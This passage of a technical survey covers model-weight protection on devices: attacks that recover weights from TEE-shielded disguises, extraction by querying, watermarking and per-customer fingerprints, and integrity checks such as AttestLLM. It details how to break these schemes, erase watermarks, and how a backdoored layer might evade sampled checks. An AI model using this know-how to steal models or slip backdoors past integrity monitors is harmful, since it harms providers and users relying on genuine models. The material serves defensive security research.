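ArrowRevelio works only with the exact public model the provider started from. When Liu and colleagues gave it a different GPT-2 model with the same architecture but pretrained separately, it matched 0.09% of the columns, and the reconstructed model scored 51.83%, about chance, on a task with two possible answers. A provider that trains its own model from scratch is therefore safe from this attack. Hiding which public model was used helps less, because the attacker can try every public model of the right shape and see which one clearly matches.

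An obvious repair is to use several mask directions instead of one. The number of directions, r, is the mask's *rank*. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, whose columns contain 768 numbers, by having it label film reviews as positive or negative.

| Rank of the mask | TEE's extra arithmetic, as a share of doing all protected multiplications itself | Agreement between stolen and original model |
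|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.05% |

At rank 512, the attack still recovered the column order almost perfectly, but it failed to rebuild the weights. The mask covered two-thirds of each column's directions, and the attacker could not separate the mask from the weights there. But at that rank the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU. Rank 256 halves the TEE's arithmetic, but the attacker's copy still scores well above the 50% agreement that guessing would produce. The middle column counts operations but not the time to move data, so the actual tradeoff may be worse.

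### Refreshing the disguise

Several schemes change the disguise every few rounds so that an attacker can't study one version for long, but Zhou and colleagues found that this can help the attacker. Their attack, Collapse, compares several disguised versions of the same weights and works on the combined form (W + S + L)DΠ, so it applies to every scheme built from the four blocks.

Collapse first works out which columns in two versions come from the same private column. Suppose the attacker takes 32 columns from each version and the mask has rank 2. If both groups come from the same 32 private columns, all 64 exposed columns are combinations of only 36 vectors: the 32 private columns and 2 mask directions from each version. If the groups share few private columns, the 64 columns are independent. The attacker can count the independent columns with a routine calculation, and finds a matching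 group by swapping columns in and out until the count drops to 36. Four matched versions are then enough to isolate the low-rank masks and subtract them.

The attacker uses the public backbone to recover the original column order, as in ArrowMatch, and to find the entries that the sparse mask changed, which differ from the public weights by far more than fine-tuning would explain. The attacker replaces these entries with public values, then trains the reconstructed model on a small labelled set, at most 1% of the original training data, to correct the remaining errors.

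Zhou and colleagues tried this on ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Stolen copies of models protected by the five published schemes they tested averaged 90.3% to 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% when the models had no protection. An attacker with the same labelled data and only the public backbone reached 62.5%. Collapse still reached 90.0% against the combined form with all four blocks.

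These experiments ran each combination once and reproduced only how each scheme disguises its weights, leaving out any other protection in the complete systems. The gap between 62.5% and 90% is far too large for either limitation to explain. But Collapse, like ArrowRevelio, relies on a public backbone, so a provider whose model isn't built on one would need a separate analysis.

### Noise prepared in advance

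*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) presents an attack that does not need a backbone. It examines how TEEs hide the intermediate values they send to the GPU.

TransLinkGuard stores the weights in a secret order, and the TEE must put the incoming values in the matching order. An attacker could learn the order by comparing the values before and after this step, so the TEE adds random noise m to the values x before reordering them. Leaving the reordering aside, the GPU calculates (x + m)W, and the TEE subtracts mW to get xW. This is a *one-time pad*, which is secure if the noise is truly random and the TEE never reuses it.

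Removing the noise is again the difficulty, because calculating mW takes as much work as calculating xW. For Llama-3-8B, the matrix takes 224 MB in the number format the method needs, and the multiplication takes over 70 milliseconds per layer. Saini and colleagues measured a wait of 187 seconds before the first token of a reply.

The shortcut is to prepare a few noise vectors at the start, often 10, along with their products with W. The TEE then makes new noise by adding the prepared vectors in random proportions:

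m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α₁₀n₁₀

Combining the stored products in the same proportions gives mW. This cuts memory to about 0.7 MB per layer and the wait for the first token to 3.61 seconds. But every m is now a combination of the same 10 vectors, while the values it hides have 14,336 dimensions.

The owner of the device exploits this by sending the TEE a list of zeros. The output is pure noise, and a little over 10 such samples are enough to find all the directions the noise can take. The owner then sends a list with a single 1 in it and removes those directions from the output to see where the 1 landed. Repeating this for every position reveals the secret order.

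Recovering one layer's secret order in Llama-3-8B took 6.2 minutes on a single processor thread. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. For a model with 405 billion weights, one layer took about 100 minutes. The copy of Llama-3-8B scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

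Preparing more noise vectors only makes the attack take proportionally longer, and a TEE with 128 MB of memory has room for at most 56 per layer in this model. Using a random subset each time also fails, because the owner can collect more samples.

Saini and colleagues ran the attacks on their own simulations of the protocols. The flaw follows from the algebra, so a real system that prepares noise this way would have it too. But the owner has to feed chosen values into the TEE, whereas ArrowRevelio and Collapse only require observing a device that is working normally. A TEE that could check its inputs might stop the owner. Soter and TSQP already check the GPU's work by hiding test inputs with known answers among the real ones, but they build the test inputs from a small prepared set. Saini and colleagues show that an attacker can recognise these inputs, compute them correctly, and change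 the results for everything else.

### Newer schemes

Cryptographers distinguish existing attacks from *adaptive* attacks, which someone designs to break a particular defence after studying how it works. ArrowCloak withstood ArrowMatch, the attack its designers built it to stop, but failed against two later attacks that took its shared mask into account. A new scheme that has been shown to withstand only existing attacks has the same kind of evidence behind it as ArrowCloak had in 2025.

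Zhou and colleagues say this openly about their own proposal. Their extended scheme mixes columns, so that each exposed column combines two private ones. In the example, twice the first private column plus three times the second gives (18.7, −0.6), whose cosines with the public columns are 0.57 and 0.82, so it clearly matches neither. The scheme mixes the rows as well:

O(W) = M₁⁻¹(W + L + S)M₂

M₁ and M₂ are secret mixing matrices with only a few non-zero entries per row, so the TEE can undo them with little computation. To keep the result correct, the TEE also multiplies the input by M₁ before sending it to the GPU.

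Collapse reached an average accuracy of 62.2% against this scheme, about the same as an attacker without the disguised weights. But the results varied by task. Collapse did much worse than the public backbone alone on one image task (53% against 68%) and much better on one language task (67% against 51%). A real attacker could try both methods and keep the better copy, which would give an average of 65.6% across the nine tests, compared with 62.4% for the backbone alone. This small difference could be random variation, but the tests don't rule out a leak from the weights. Zhou and colleagues used Collapse without adapting it to the new mixing steps, and they claim no general security for the scheme.

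The extended scheme took 903 milliseconds to process one of BERT-base's 12 blocks, against 923 for ArrowCloak. The GPU accounted for under 5 of those milliseconds, and the TEE and data transfers took the rest. At that speed, the whole model would need about 11 seconds for a text of 768 tokens. Better software would reduce this time, but the prototype is not evidence that the approach is fast enough for a phone.

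*Amulet* takes the TEE out of the middle of the calculation. It multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by dense random matrices, so that the GPU receives A⁻¹WB, and it disguises the input as PXA. The GPU's result is then

(PXA)(A⁻¹WB) = P(XW)B

The next layer's disguise begins with B⁻¹, which cancels the B, so the GPU can continue through the whole model. Special versions of the steps between multiplications keep the disguise intact. The TEE only disguises the input at the beginning and restores the answer at the end. On a laptop, this method took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the model unprotected on the GPU, but was 8 to 9 times as fast as running it entirely in the TEE.

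Amulet supports its design with an information-theoretic argument, which would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power and is a much stronger kind of argument than surviving a list of attacks. Amulet states that the *mutual information* between each layer's weights and everything the attacker observes is zero, meaning that the observations don't change what the attacker should believe about the weights. If A and B were perfectly random, A⁻¹WB could have come from almost any weight matrix of the same size, so matching columns to a public backbone wouldn't help an attacker.

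The argument has gaps. The theorems assume that A and B are drawn uniformly from all invertible matrices, but no such uniform distribution exists over the real numbers. The system instead draws their entries between −1 and 1. If every private weight were a thousand times larger, the exposed numbers would be too, so they reveal the general size of the weights.

The layers also share random matrices. In the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, the GPU receives two disguised matrices, N⁻¹VS and S⁻¹UN, where V and U are private. Multiplying them cancels S and leaves N⁻¹(VU)N. The diagonal entries of this matrix have the same sum as those of VU, whatever N is, so the attacker learns an exact fact about the private weights. That fact is far from enough to steal the model, but it contradicts the claim that combining the layers leaks nothing. An attacker who also has the public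 backbone might be able to do more with such relations. Amulet's evaluation compares the statistics of disguised and original weights but includes no attempt to recover the original weights.

Amulet also prepares fresh random material for every run, which avoids the flaw that Saini and colleagues exploited. For GPT-2-small, a language model with about 124 million weights, preparation took 0.72 seconds per run, and the device can do it while idle. That preparation time suits a classifier that runs once per request, but a chat model runs once for each token it writes, so a 200-token reply could use up about 145 seconds of preparation.

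*MirageNet* (2026) targets image models. The GPU applies a set of shared filters, called patches, and a set of deliberately damaged filters to the image. The TEE combines the patch results in secret proportions and restores the secret order of the filters, which takes only microseconds per layer. Algebraically, the difference between a true filter and its damaged version looks like a low-rank mask, and the GPU can see the patches that make up the mask. An attack like ArrowRevelio, which removes the mask's directions before matching, would therefore be a natural test. MirageNet also adds one-time pads whose effects are calculated in advance. These pads are safe only if the TEE never builds them from a small reusable set.

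Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tried their attacks on TensorShield, Amulet or MirageNet. TensorShield assumes an attacker who knows how the protection works, but it can place some of its critical tensors on the GPU in disguised form. If the disguise preserves column directions, ArrowMatch would apply to those tensors.

### Fitting a scheme to the example

The provider in the example has weights of only 4 bits each, which also limits how it can disguise them. Swapping and scaling columns keeps this format, since the device can store one factor per column. Adding a mask or mixing columns produces values that no longer fit the 16 levels. The provider could store the disguised weights at 16 bits, which would use four times as much of the phone's memory, or round them and lose accuracy. Swapping and scaling therefore fit a phone best, but a public backbone also undoes them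 most easily.

These schemes need the phone maker's cooperation, just as full-model protection does. A provider that has that cooperation might do better to run the whole model in the TEE, if the hardware allows it. Partitioning makes more sense on a server with an older GPU that has no protection of its own.

Even an unbreakable disguise leaves the model's answers visible. Amulet and TensorShield aim only to limit the attacker to querying the model and collecting its replies. Zhou and colleagues measured 62.5% for an attacker without the weights, but they assumed a labelled set no larger than 1% of the training data. A phone's owner can make far more queries than that unless something limits the number of queries.

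## Limiting queries and tracing copies

Hiding the weights doesn't prevent model extraction, because an attacker can train a surrogate using only questions and the model's answers to them. The surrogate's weights don't have to match the provider's.

*TinyMLOps* (2022), a review of the practical problems of running models on small devices, notes that a cloud service might detect from the volume of requests that someone is copying a model, but the same queries on a device will probably go unnoticed. The provider has no query log or limit unless the device itself maintains them. A phone that takes 10 seconds per answer can produce 8,640 answers a day offline.

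### How many answers a copy takes

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) measured this for image classifiers fine-tuned from a public backbone with LoRA. The attacker knows the names of the categories, such as bird species. A language model writes descriptions of each category, and an image generator turns them into pictures. The attacker's surrogate model classifies the pictures. To save queries, the attacker sends the provider's model only the pictures that the surrogate misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. The table shows accuracy after 10,000 queries.

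| Task | Provider's model | Copy from the same backbone | Copy from a different backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.1% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| Everyday objects | 94.5% | 89.3% | 65.0% |
| Types of room | 85.5% | 82.6% | 65.1% |
| Dishes of food | 91.1% | 80.6% | 44.5% |
| Flowers | 98.7% | 87.5% | 61.2% |

An attacker with the same backbone only has to learn the fine-tuning, so it needs fewer answers. The effect was even larger for KnockoffNets, an older attack that uses ordinary pictures. On birds, it reached 71% with the same backbone and 7% with the other one. But the other backbone was trained on a smaller image collection by a different method, so part of the gap may come from a worse starting point.

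Giving less detailed answers protects the provider only a little. When the model returned just its top category instead of a probability for each category, a simpler version of the attack fell from 75% to 67% on birds.

There is no clear number of queries that produces a useful copy of a language model. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the answers of one with 70 billion. After 1,000 queries, the copies made by six extraction methods averaged 56% to 61% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. When the researchers ran four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, one method's accuracy stayed level as the number rose, one improved slightly and two got worse. The small model could already answer many of the questions before training, so these scores don't show how much it learned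 from the larger one. An attacker copying the 3-billion-weight model in the example would have an easier task, because the copy could be just as large and start from the same backbone.

### Limiting the number of answers

If the weights are in protected hardware, the provider can also limit how often the model runs. It signs a message that allows, for example, device 4711 to produce 10,000 answers with version 3 of the model. The protected program checks the signature, counts each answer and stops at the limit. VECODI, by Kiri and colleagues, enforces such a limit from the secure world and lets the provider set the number. *TinyMLOps* describes using the same idea to sell customers packages of answers in advance, but notes that counting securely on an untrusted, offline device is difficult.

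The main difficulty is storing the counter securely. An owner could copy the phone's storage while the counter is at zero, use all 10,000 answers, and then restore the copy. Encrypting the counter doesn't prevent this, because the old encrypted value is still valid. The device needs storage that only the TEE can write to, or a hardware counter that can only go up. The program also has to count each answer before releasing it. Otherwise, the owner could cut the power after receiving each answer but before the program counts it.

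When a customer reaches the query limit, the provider can send a new signed allowance, with a serial number so that the device can't accept it twice. A device that spends months offline needs a larger allowance from the start, which also lets an attacker collect more answers.

Choosing a query limit is harder than enforcing it. Suppose the provider allows 1,000 answers a month, or about 33 a day, which would be enough for many users of a chat assistant. An attacker with one phone would need ten months to collect 10,000 answers, but an attacker with ten phones would need only one month. A security camera that classifies one picture a minute uses 10,000 answers in a week of normal operation, so no workable limit would stop its owner from collecting that many.

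An attacker can also pool answers from many devices. If the provider allows 10,000 answers per device, 1,000 devices can supply 10 million. At $200 for each second-hand phone, 1,000 phones would cost $200,000, and the attacker could resell them afterwards. Sun and colleagues estimated that developing a face-recognition model cost $772,040. The provider might notice one account renewing the limit on many phones, but not if the attacker uses many accounts. Limits are therefore useful against a single curious owner but much weaker against a company.

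The device could also look for suspicious queries. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that two detectors recognised an attack that generated its own follow-up queries, but could hardly tell an attacker's ordinary-looking queries from normal use. A detector on a phone is also limited because it sees only that phone's share of the queries.

A provider can also make the answers less useful for training a copy. Wang, Teng and colleagues trained two fine-tuned versions of a model to give different answers with similar accuracy, and chose one at random for each query. In a test on bird images, this cut the KnockoffNets attack's result from 71% to 21%, but lowered that of their own attack by only about 10 percentage points.

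### Marks that show who owns a model

If a copy gets out anyway, the provider may want to prove where it came from. A watermark is a hidden, testable property that the provider puts in the model for this purpose. *TinyMLOps* lists three qualities designers have to balance: the mark should barely affect the model's normal performance, survive changes to the model, and hold enough information.

Some marks are patterns in the weights, so the provider needs the suspect's model file to check them. Others are unusual responses to secret inputs, called triggers, which the provider can test through the suspect's app. For example, a traffic-sign model might normally recognise a stop sign but answer "go straight" when the picture contains a particular small pattern. An unrelated model would almost never do this. This kind of mark is a backdoor, so anyone who learns the trigger can use it to fool the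 model.

Language models can also carry a mark in their choice of words, but the software that runs the model often adds this mark. In that case, a thief who has the weights can avoid the mark by running them with other software.

### Marking apps that are already on sale

Developers usually add watermarks during training, which is too late for apps already on sale. *THEMIS*, a tool by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, would let an app store add them to those apps. Models in Google's TFLite format are read-only and lack the functions needed for training, so THEMIS first extracts the model and rebuilds it as an editable file.

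It then calculates new weights for the model's last layer without training. That layer turns its input x into a score for each category:

scores = xW + b

W contains the layer's weights, and b is a list of constants. For pictures that contain the trigger, THEMIS swaps the scores of the correct category and the watermark category. If "stop" scored 9 and "go straight" scored 2, "stop" now gets 2 and "go straight" gets 9. THEMIS then solves the equation for the weights that come closest to producing the swapped scores, and puts the edited model back into the app.

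Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried THEMIS on 403 Android apps from Google Play, which contained 1,366 models. It worked on 327 apps (81.14%), which still ran and gave the expected answer to the trigger. The other apps resisted repackaging or used decryption functions that the tool didn't recognise. These obstacles also slow down thieves, so some of the apps that THEMIS can't mark are harder to steal from.

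The mark reduces a model's accuracy, and the loss depends on how much suitable data the app store can find. In laboratory tests with plenty of data, the loss was less than one percentage point. When nothing was known about the model's categories, it was as high as 12.76 points, which would be unacceptable for an app that recognises skin cancer.

The researchers count a model as stolen if at least 40% of the trigger pictures produce the watermark answer. They chose this threshold after testing 100 marked and 100 unmarked models, and the unmarked ones stayed well below it. But 100 unmarked models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 3%, which would produce about 300 false accusations in a scan of 10,000 unmarked models. A store would need to test many more unmarked models before relying on the threshold.

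The mark survived three extraction attacks. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or *pruning*, which removes less important weights. They reasoned that the read-only format prevents both. This reason is weak because THEMIS itself makes the files editable, and a thief could also fine-tune them with REOM, which Huang, Zheng and colleagues include in their survey. A thief who controls the app could blur each picture slightly before it reaches the model, which might destroy the trigger without changing any weights.

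### Marks that identify one copy

An ownership mark can't show who leaked the model if every customer has the same one. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. Mistral, a French AI company, blamed another leak on an employee of a customer with early access. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites both cases as reasons to give each customer a different mark.

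PPMoE is a system for *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Such models can be large and still run on a customer's machine. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights but uses only 5.1 billion per token, and fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

PPMoE gives each customer a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The provider trains one small LoRA adapter for every value at every position, or 4 × 16 = 64 in total. To make a customer's copy, it merges the 16 adapters for that customer's code into the model's weights, with no further training. Each position also has a secret trigger phrase. When that phrase appears in a prompt, the adapter for that position causes the router to select a particular expert, which reveals the symbol.

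If the provider has the suspect model's weights, it can observe the router directly. If it can only query the model, it collects the model's answers to the trigger prompts and uses its adapters to build candidate copies. It then finds the candidate most likely to have produced those answers and checks that this candidate is more likely to have produced them than the unmarked model. Liu, Shin and Wang made 50 copies of each of five models and read every symbol correctly from the router. Tracing from answers alone was at least 98.8% accurate.

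PPMoE would not work directly on the example's 3-billion-weight model unless that model had experts. Any copy-specific mark would also complicate delivery, because the provider planned to encrypt one 1.5 GB file for everyone, and each phone would now need at least some weights of its own. The provider could send each phone a small set of unique weights with the model key and keep the rest identical, but a thief would then know where to look for the mark.

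### How attackers weaken marks

Fine-tuning can erase a mark by teaching the model new responses. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes MEraser, an attack that first breaks the link between the trigger and its response, then retrains the model to restore its general ability. Merging the weights of several models can also dilute a mark. One countermeasure is to embed tens of thousands of marks in the same model so that removing all of them is impractical.

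A model's output can also reveal its mark. Some designs use the same response for many triggers, and *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) shows that the model then uses the words of that response unusually often in ordinary text. An attacker can find those words by comparing the model's word counts with those of another language model.

Compression weakens marks made of small changes to the weights. Suppose the 16 values available at 4 bits are 0.1 apart and the mark adds 0.01 to each weight. After rounding, only about one weight in ten changes, and the rest lose the mark. The provider therefore has to test the mark on the compressed file it will ship. Liu, Shin and Wang accept that a customer's own fine-tuning or compression may change the router's choices. If it does, they subtract the original model's weights from the suspect model's and calculate which adapters best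 explain the difference.

Customers who compare their copies are a harder problem. Suppose two customers have the codes 0110 and 0011. Subtracting one copy from the other shows that they differ in the second and fourth positions, so the customers can damage the mark there. The shared symbols in the first and third positions cancel out and stay hidden, and averaging the two copies leaves them at full strength.

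PPMoE exploits this with codes based on *Tardos codes*, which make some symbols common and others rare at each position. A rare symbol in the leaked copy is strong evidence against the few customers who have it. With PPMoE's settings, two random customers share about half of their symbols. But the length of a Tardos code has to grow with roughly the square of the number of people working together, so tracing ten people requires a code about 25 times as long as tracing two. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that many existing marks may be too short for this, and instead proposes copies that stop working when combined.

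*BlackCATT* (2026) studied models that several organisations train together. It found that simple marks worked about as well as its own method for identifying a single leaker, but failed when several participants combined their copies. Its own method did better in that case because its training included simulated combinations.

### Marks that survive extraction

A mark in the weights may disappear if the attacker trains a surrogate model instead of stealing the file. In *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore mark the model's *logits*, the raw scores behind its answers. Tiny manufacturing differences give every chip its own signature, which their method adds to the logits. A surrogate trained on these scores picks up the signature of the device that produced them. The attacker must see the scores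 for this to work, but a phone app can hide them and show only the final answer. Pooling answers from many phones would also mix their signatures.

Marks in text have worked poorly so far. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three methods, and only one mark clearly reached the copy. Another frequently left no detectable trace. For the third, the detector sometimes scored copies trained on marked answers lower than copies trained on unmarked ones. Attackers can also paraphrase the answers automatically before training on them. This weakened the mark that had clearly reached the copy and reduced the copy's accuracy by only two percentage points, although the copy's style became much less like the original's.

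### What a detected mark proves

A detected mark is statistical evidence that the suspect's model came from the marked one. It doesn't show how the suspect got the model. A copy-specific mark identifies a phone or a customer account, but malware may have taken the weights from an innocent owner, or a reseller may have copied them before the sale.

The provider also has to show that it chose the trigger before the dispute began. With enough attempts, a dishonest company can find inputs that make somebody else's model respond oddly and claim them as its own watermark. A thief can add a second mark to a stolen model and claim to be the owner. The provider can deal with both problems by publishing a hash of its secret triggers, with a reliable date, before it releases the model.

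Legal use of these marks appears to be mostly a proposal so far. Liu, Shin and Wang expect owners to query a suspect's service first, then obtain the weights through a court order or on the grey market. They describe obtaining weights as common practice in copyright disputes, but they name no case in which a court relied on a watermark. A judge would probably want to know the false-alarm rate, so the small number of unmarked models in the THEMIS tests matters. A provider needs less proof to end a customer's contract or ask an app store to investigate. But it has to find the copy first, and it may never find one that a thief uses privately.

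## Detecting an altered or replaced model

Some people gain by altering a model or replacing it with another under the provider's name, whereas a thief wants a stolen model to keep working as released. Users of the altered or replacement model are relying on something the provider never tested, and they will probably blame the provider for its mistakes.

| What happens | Example | Who suffers | Does the file still match a genuine release? |
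|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A reseller installs a cheaper model before selling the phone | the buyer, and the companies whose names are on the phone and app | no |
| Altered copy | Somebody adds a backdoor and publishes the copy under the provider's name | people and companies that download it, and the provider's reputation | no |
| Rollback | A device returns to an old version with a known flaw | the user, or whoever relies on the result if the owner did it | yes, an old one |
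| Memory fault | A bit flips after the model has loaded | the user | yes |
| Changed settings | An app uses a different prompt, temperature or image format | the user, or whoever relies on the result | yes |

In the last three cases, comparing the file with known releases isn't enough. The phone's owner may even want a rollback. For example, a teenager might reinstall an old version of an age-check model that accepted a printed photograph, which would harm the platform using the check.

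Changes to settings are often accidental. For example, an image model trained on pixels in red, green, blue order will make more mistakes if an app supplies them in blue, green, red order.

### Signing the release

The basic defence is a signed *manifest*, a short file that lists the model's name, version and hash. When the device loads the model, it hashes the file, compares the hash with the one in the manifest, and checks the manifest's signature with the provider's public key. If a phone can hash 1 GB per second, hashing the 1.5 GB file in the example takes 1.5 seconds. The device has to store the public key where an attacker can't replace it, such as in the TEE. Otherwise a reseller could install its own key and sign its own model. The manifest can also list the approved settings and image format, but this only helps if the app enforces them.

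A signature doesn't stop rollback to an older model, because the signature on version 2 remains valid after the provider releases version 3. The device also needs to store a minimum version number in a counter that can only go up. The provider then can't return devices to version 2 if version 3 is faulty, but it can sign the version 2 weights again as version 4.

A hash check at load, like the measurements a phone makes at start-up, cannot detect later changes. If malware with control of the operating system later overwrites some weights in memory, the app keeps using the altered weights until it reloads the model. If the app reads the file once to check it and again to load it, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads, so the app should hash the same bytes that it will use.

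The TEE could repeat the check on the weights in memory. The manifest could list a hash for each of the file's 100 blocks of 15 MB. The TEE would hash one block at a time in a secret random order, taking about 15 milliseconds per block, and would find any lasting change within 100 checks. However, inference software may rearrange the weights in memory to suit a particular chip, in which case the provider needs a separate list of hashes for each arrangement.

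Malware can also keep an untouched copy of the weights for the checker to read while the GPU uses an altered copy. To prevent this, the checker has to know which memory the GPU is reading. This usually takes a hypervisor or other software that the main operating system can't control.

Repeated hashing also catches accidental faults, such as flipped bits. If a model's weights can take 16 values spaced 0.1 apart, flipping the most significant bit of one weight changes it by 0.8. A single flip among 3 billion weights will usually do little harm, but a hash mismatch doesn't show whether a flip is harmless or serious. The device can reload the affected block from storage instead of refusing to run the model, and warn the owner if faults keep happening.

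### A fingerprint in the weights

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) puts the evidence in the model's weights instead of a separate list, to help a device maker ensure that only models it has authorised can run on its hardware.

Each device has a secret code. For a device with the code 0010111, the maker turns each 0 into −1 and each 1 into +1, and uses these numbers to combine seven secret vectors:

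f = −u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ + u₅ + u₆ + u₇

The maker then fine-tunes the model with an extra term in its training objective:

L = L₀ + γ · mean((f − Xw)²)

L₀ is the model's ordinary error, w is a list of averages taken from one layer's weights, X is a secret random matrix, and γ controls the strength of the mark. Training brings Xw close to f with little harm to the model, changing accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points across four image classifiers.

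To check a model, the TEE copies the marked layer into its memory, calculates Xw and works out how much of each secret vector the result contains. The signs of these amounts give the seven bits, and the model stops if any bit is wrong. The TEE runs this check when the model starts, when the operating system reports a change to the model's memory, and at intervals set by a secure timer in case the operating system is compromised. Checking once per 100 images added 7.2% to running time on an Intel processor and 4.4% on a simulated protected GPU.

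Chen and colleagues added random noise to the marked layer, and even small amounts produced wrong bits in the fingerprint. But the marked layers held only 10% to 13% of each model's weights, and a change elsewhere wouldn't affect the fingerprint. The device therefore stores the weights in a secret shuffled order, which makes the marked ones hard to avoid. The researchers calculated that an attacker who overwrites more than 4% of the model at random has at most a 10% chance of going undetected. The chance is higher for an attacker who changes far less.

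Even the marked layer can change without affecting the fingerprint, because the check uses averages. If two weights in the same average are 0.3 and 0.5, an attacker can change them to 0.1 and 0.7 and leave w unchanged. The attacker would need to know which weights are averaged together. Shuffling hides this in storage, but the software that runs the model has to undo the shuffling. A hash of the same layer would catch the change. DeepAttest is therefore better suited to its original purpose, keeping unapproved models off a device, than to detecting careful alterations.

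### Checking random layers of a language model

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models with 1 to 15 billion weights. It mainly addresses resellers who replace the model that a device maker installed.

Before release, the maker assigns each layer a short secret code, averaging 20 bits. It runs the model on a chosen set of sample texts, records the values that enter each layer, and adjusts the layer until its output, multiplied by a secret matrix, gives the code. The maker adjusts the layers both before and after compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits, because compression would otherwise damage the mark. The marked models' accuracy differed from the originals' by an average of 0.15 percentage points or less.

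On the device, a program in a protected virtual machine checks the model after every 100 tokens. It picks a few layers at random, copies them into its own memory, feeds them the recorded values and compares the resulting codes. If any bit is wrong, it raises an alert and resets the device. A hypervisor watches the memory that holds the running model so that an attacker can't submit the genuine model for checking while running a different one. If the operating system doesn't respond in time, the hypervisor stops the apps.

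On a board running Android 13, the checks increased the time per token by an average of 9.3% for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit models, and raised energy use by about 7%. Running the same models piece by piece inside the TEE increased the time per token by 473% and 626%, respectively. The researchers didn't compare their method with hashing the same layers, which would be simpler and wouldn't require changing the weights.

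All the marked models passed, and no layer of any unmarked model passed. Fine-tuning four of the 32 layers of a marked 8-billion-weight model made all four fail, and fine-tuning every layer made every layer fail.

Because each check covers only a few layers, an attacker who changes a few layers may escape for a while. If the model has n layers, the attacker changes t of them, and the device examines k in each of r checks, the chance of escaping every check is

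P = [C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]ʳ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who changes 4 of 36 layers has a 0.7% chance of escaping for 1,000 tokens, if the device examines 4 layers each time. For their 3-billion-weight model, they used 28 layers and examined 2 each time. The table applies the formula to this case, which is the closest to the example.

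| Layers changed, out of 28 | Chance of escaping one check | Chance of escaping 10 checks (1,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 48% |
| 3 | 79% | 10% |
| all 28 | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who changes a single layer has about an even chance of getting through a long conversation undetected. Bringing that chance below 1% would take 63 checks, or 6,300 tokens.

The formula also assumes that an altered layer always fails the check, which Zhang and colleagues tested only with ordinary fine-tuning. A backdoor that stays inactive until it sees its trigger may barely change the layer's output on the recorded values, so the code could come out right even though the weights are wrong. A hash doesn't have this weakness because it is computed from the weights themselves rather than from their effect on a few inputs.

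The design also assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, even though the reseller has physical control of the phone. Secure boot makes this assumption reasonable while the bootloader is locked. If the reseller can unlock it and install a different operating system, that system may skip the checks, and a distant provider would learn of this only through remote attestation.

### Tokens for microcontrollers

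A microcontroller may have too little memory for a protected virtual machine, but its model is small enough to hash in full. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025) describes a way for such a device to report on its platform and its model. The test device, an STM32H573 board, had 640 kB of working memory and ran a model that detects abnormal machine sounds.

The device answers a request with two signed messages called *attestation tokens*. The platform token describes the chip and its software, and the device signs it with a key from the chip maker. The model token describes the model, including its version, source and hash, and is signed with the device maker's key. The model token also contains a hash of the platform token, so an attacker can't combine a healthy device's platform token with another device's model token. It includes a nonce from the verifier to prevent an attacker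 from reusing an old token.

The platform token alone wouldn't show which model is in use if the model is stored separately from the main program. Keeping the tokens separate also lets the device maker change what it reports about the model without altering the chip maker's software. The model's description may be valuable, so the device can encrypt parts of it, such as the architecture. Before the device creates any tokens, the party requesting them must prove it knows the hash of the model's weights.

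This scheme also helps against rollback. The device's secure boot checks each new program image before installing it, but an old image still has a genuine signature. A verifier that reads the version in the model token can refuse to rely on the device until it updates.

If the main application calculates the model's hash and the secure part of the chip only signs it, malicious code that takes over the application could supply the expected hash. A stolen signing key would also defeat the check, as it does on servers.

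### Copies on public websites

Many providers publish their weights, and anyone can then modify a copy and upload it elsewhere. In this case the provider has no device to check, so the company that downloads the copy has to find out whether it is genuine.

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026 for companies that deploy open-weight models. They advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. *Provenance* means where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. A company should verify the model's signature to confirm that it has the file the developer published, and only then test how the model behaves. If the developer didn't sign the model, the company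 should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

The order also matters for ordinary computer security. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can run code as soon as a program loads the file. Loading an untrusted Pickle file to test the model's behaviour could therefore infect the machine before the test begins.

The provider needs to sign each compressed or fine-tuned version of a model separately, because each has a different hash. A signature for the 16-bit version does not work for checking a 4-bit copy, even if nobody has tampered with the copy. Checking these versions matters because, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance on tasks.

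### Why tests can't replace provenance

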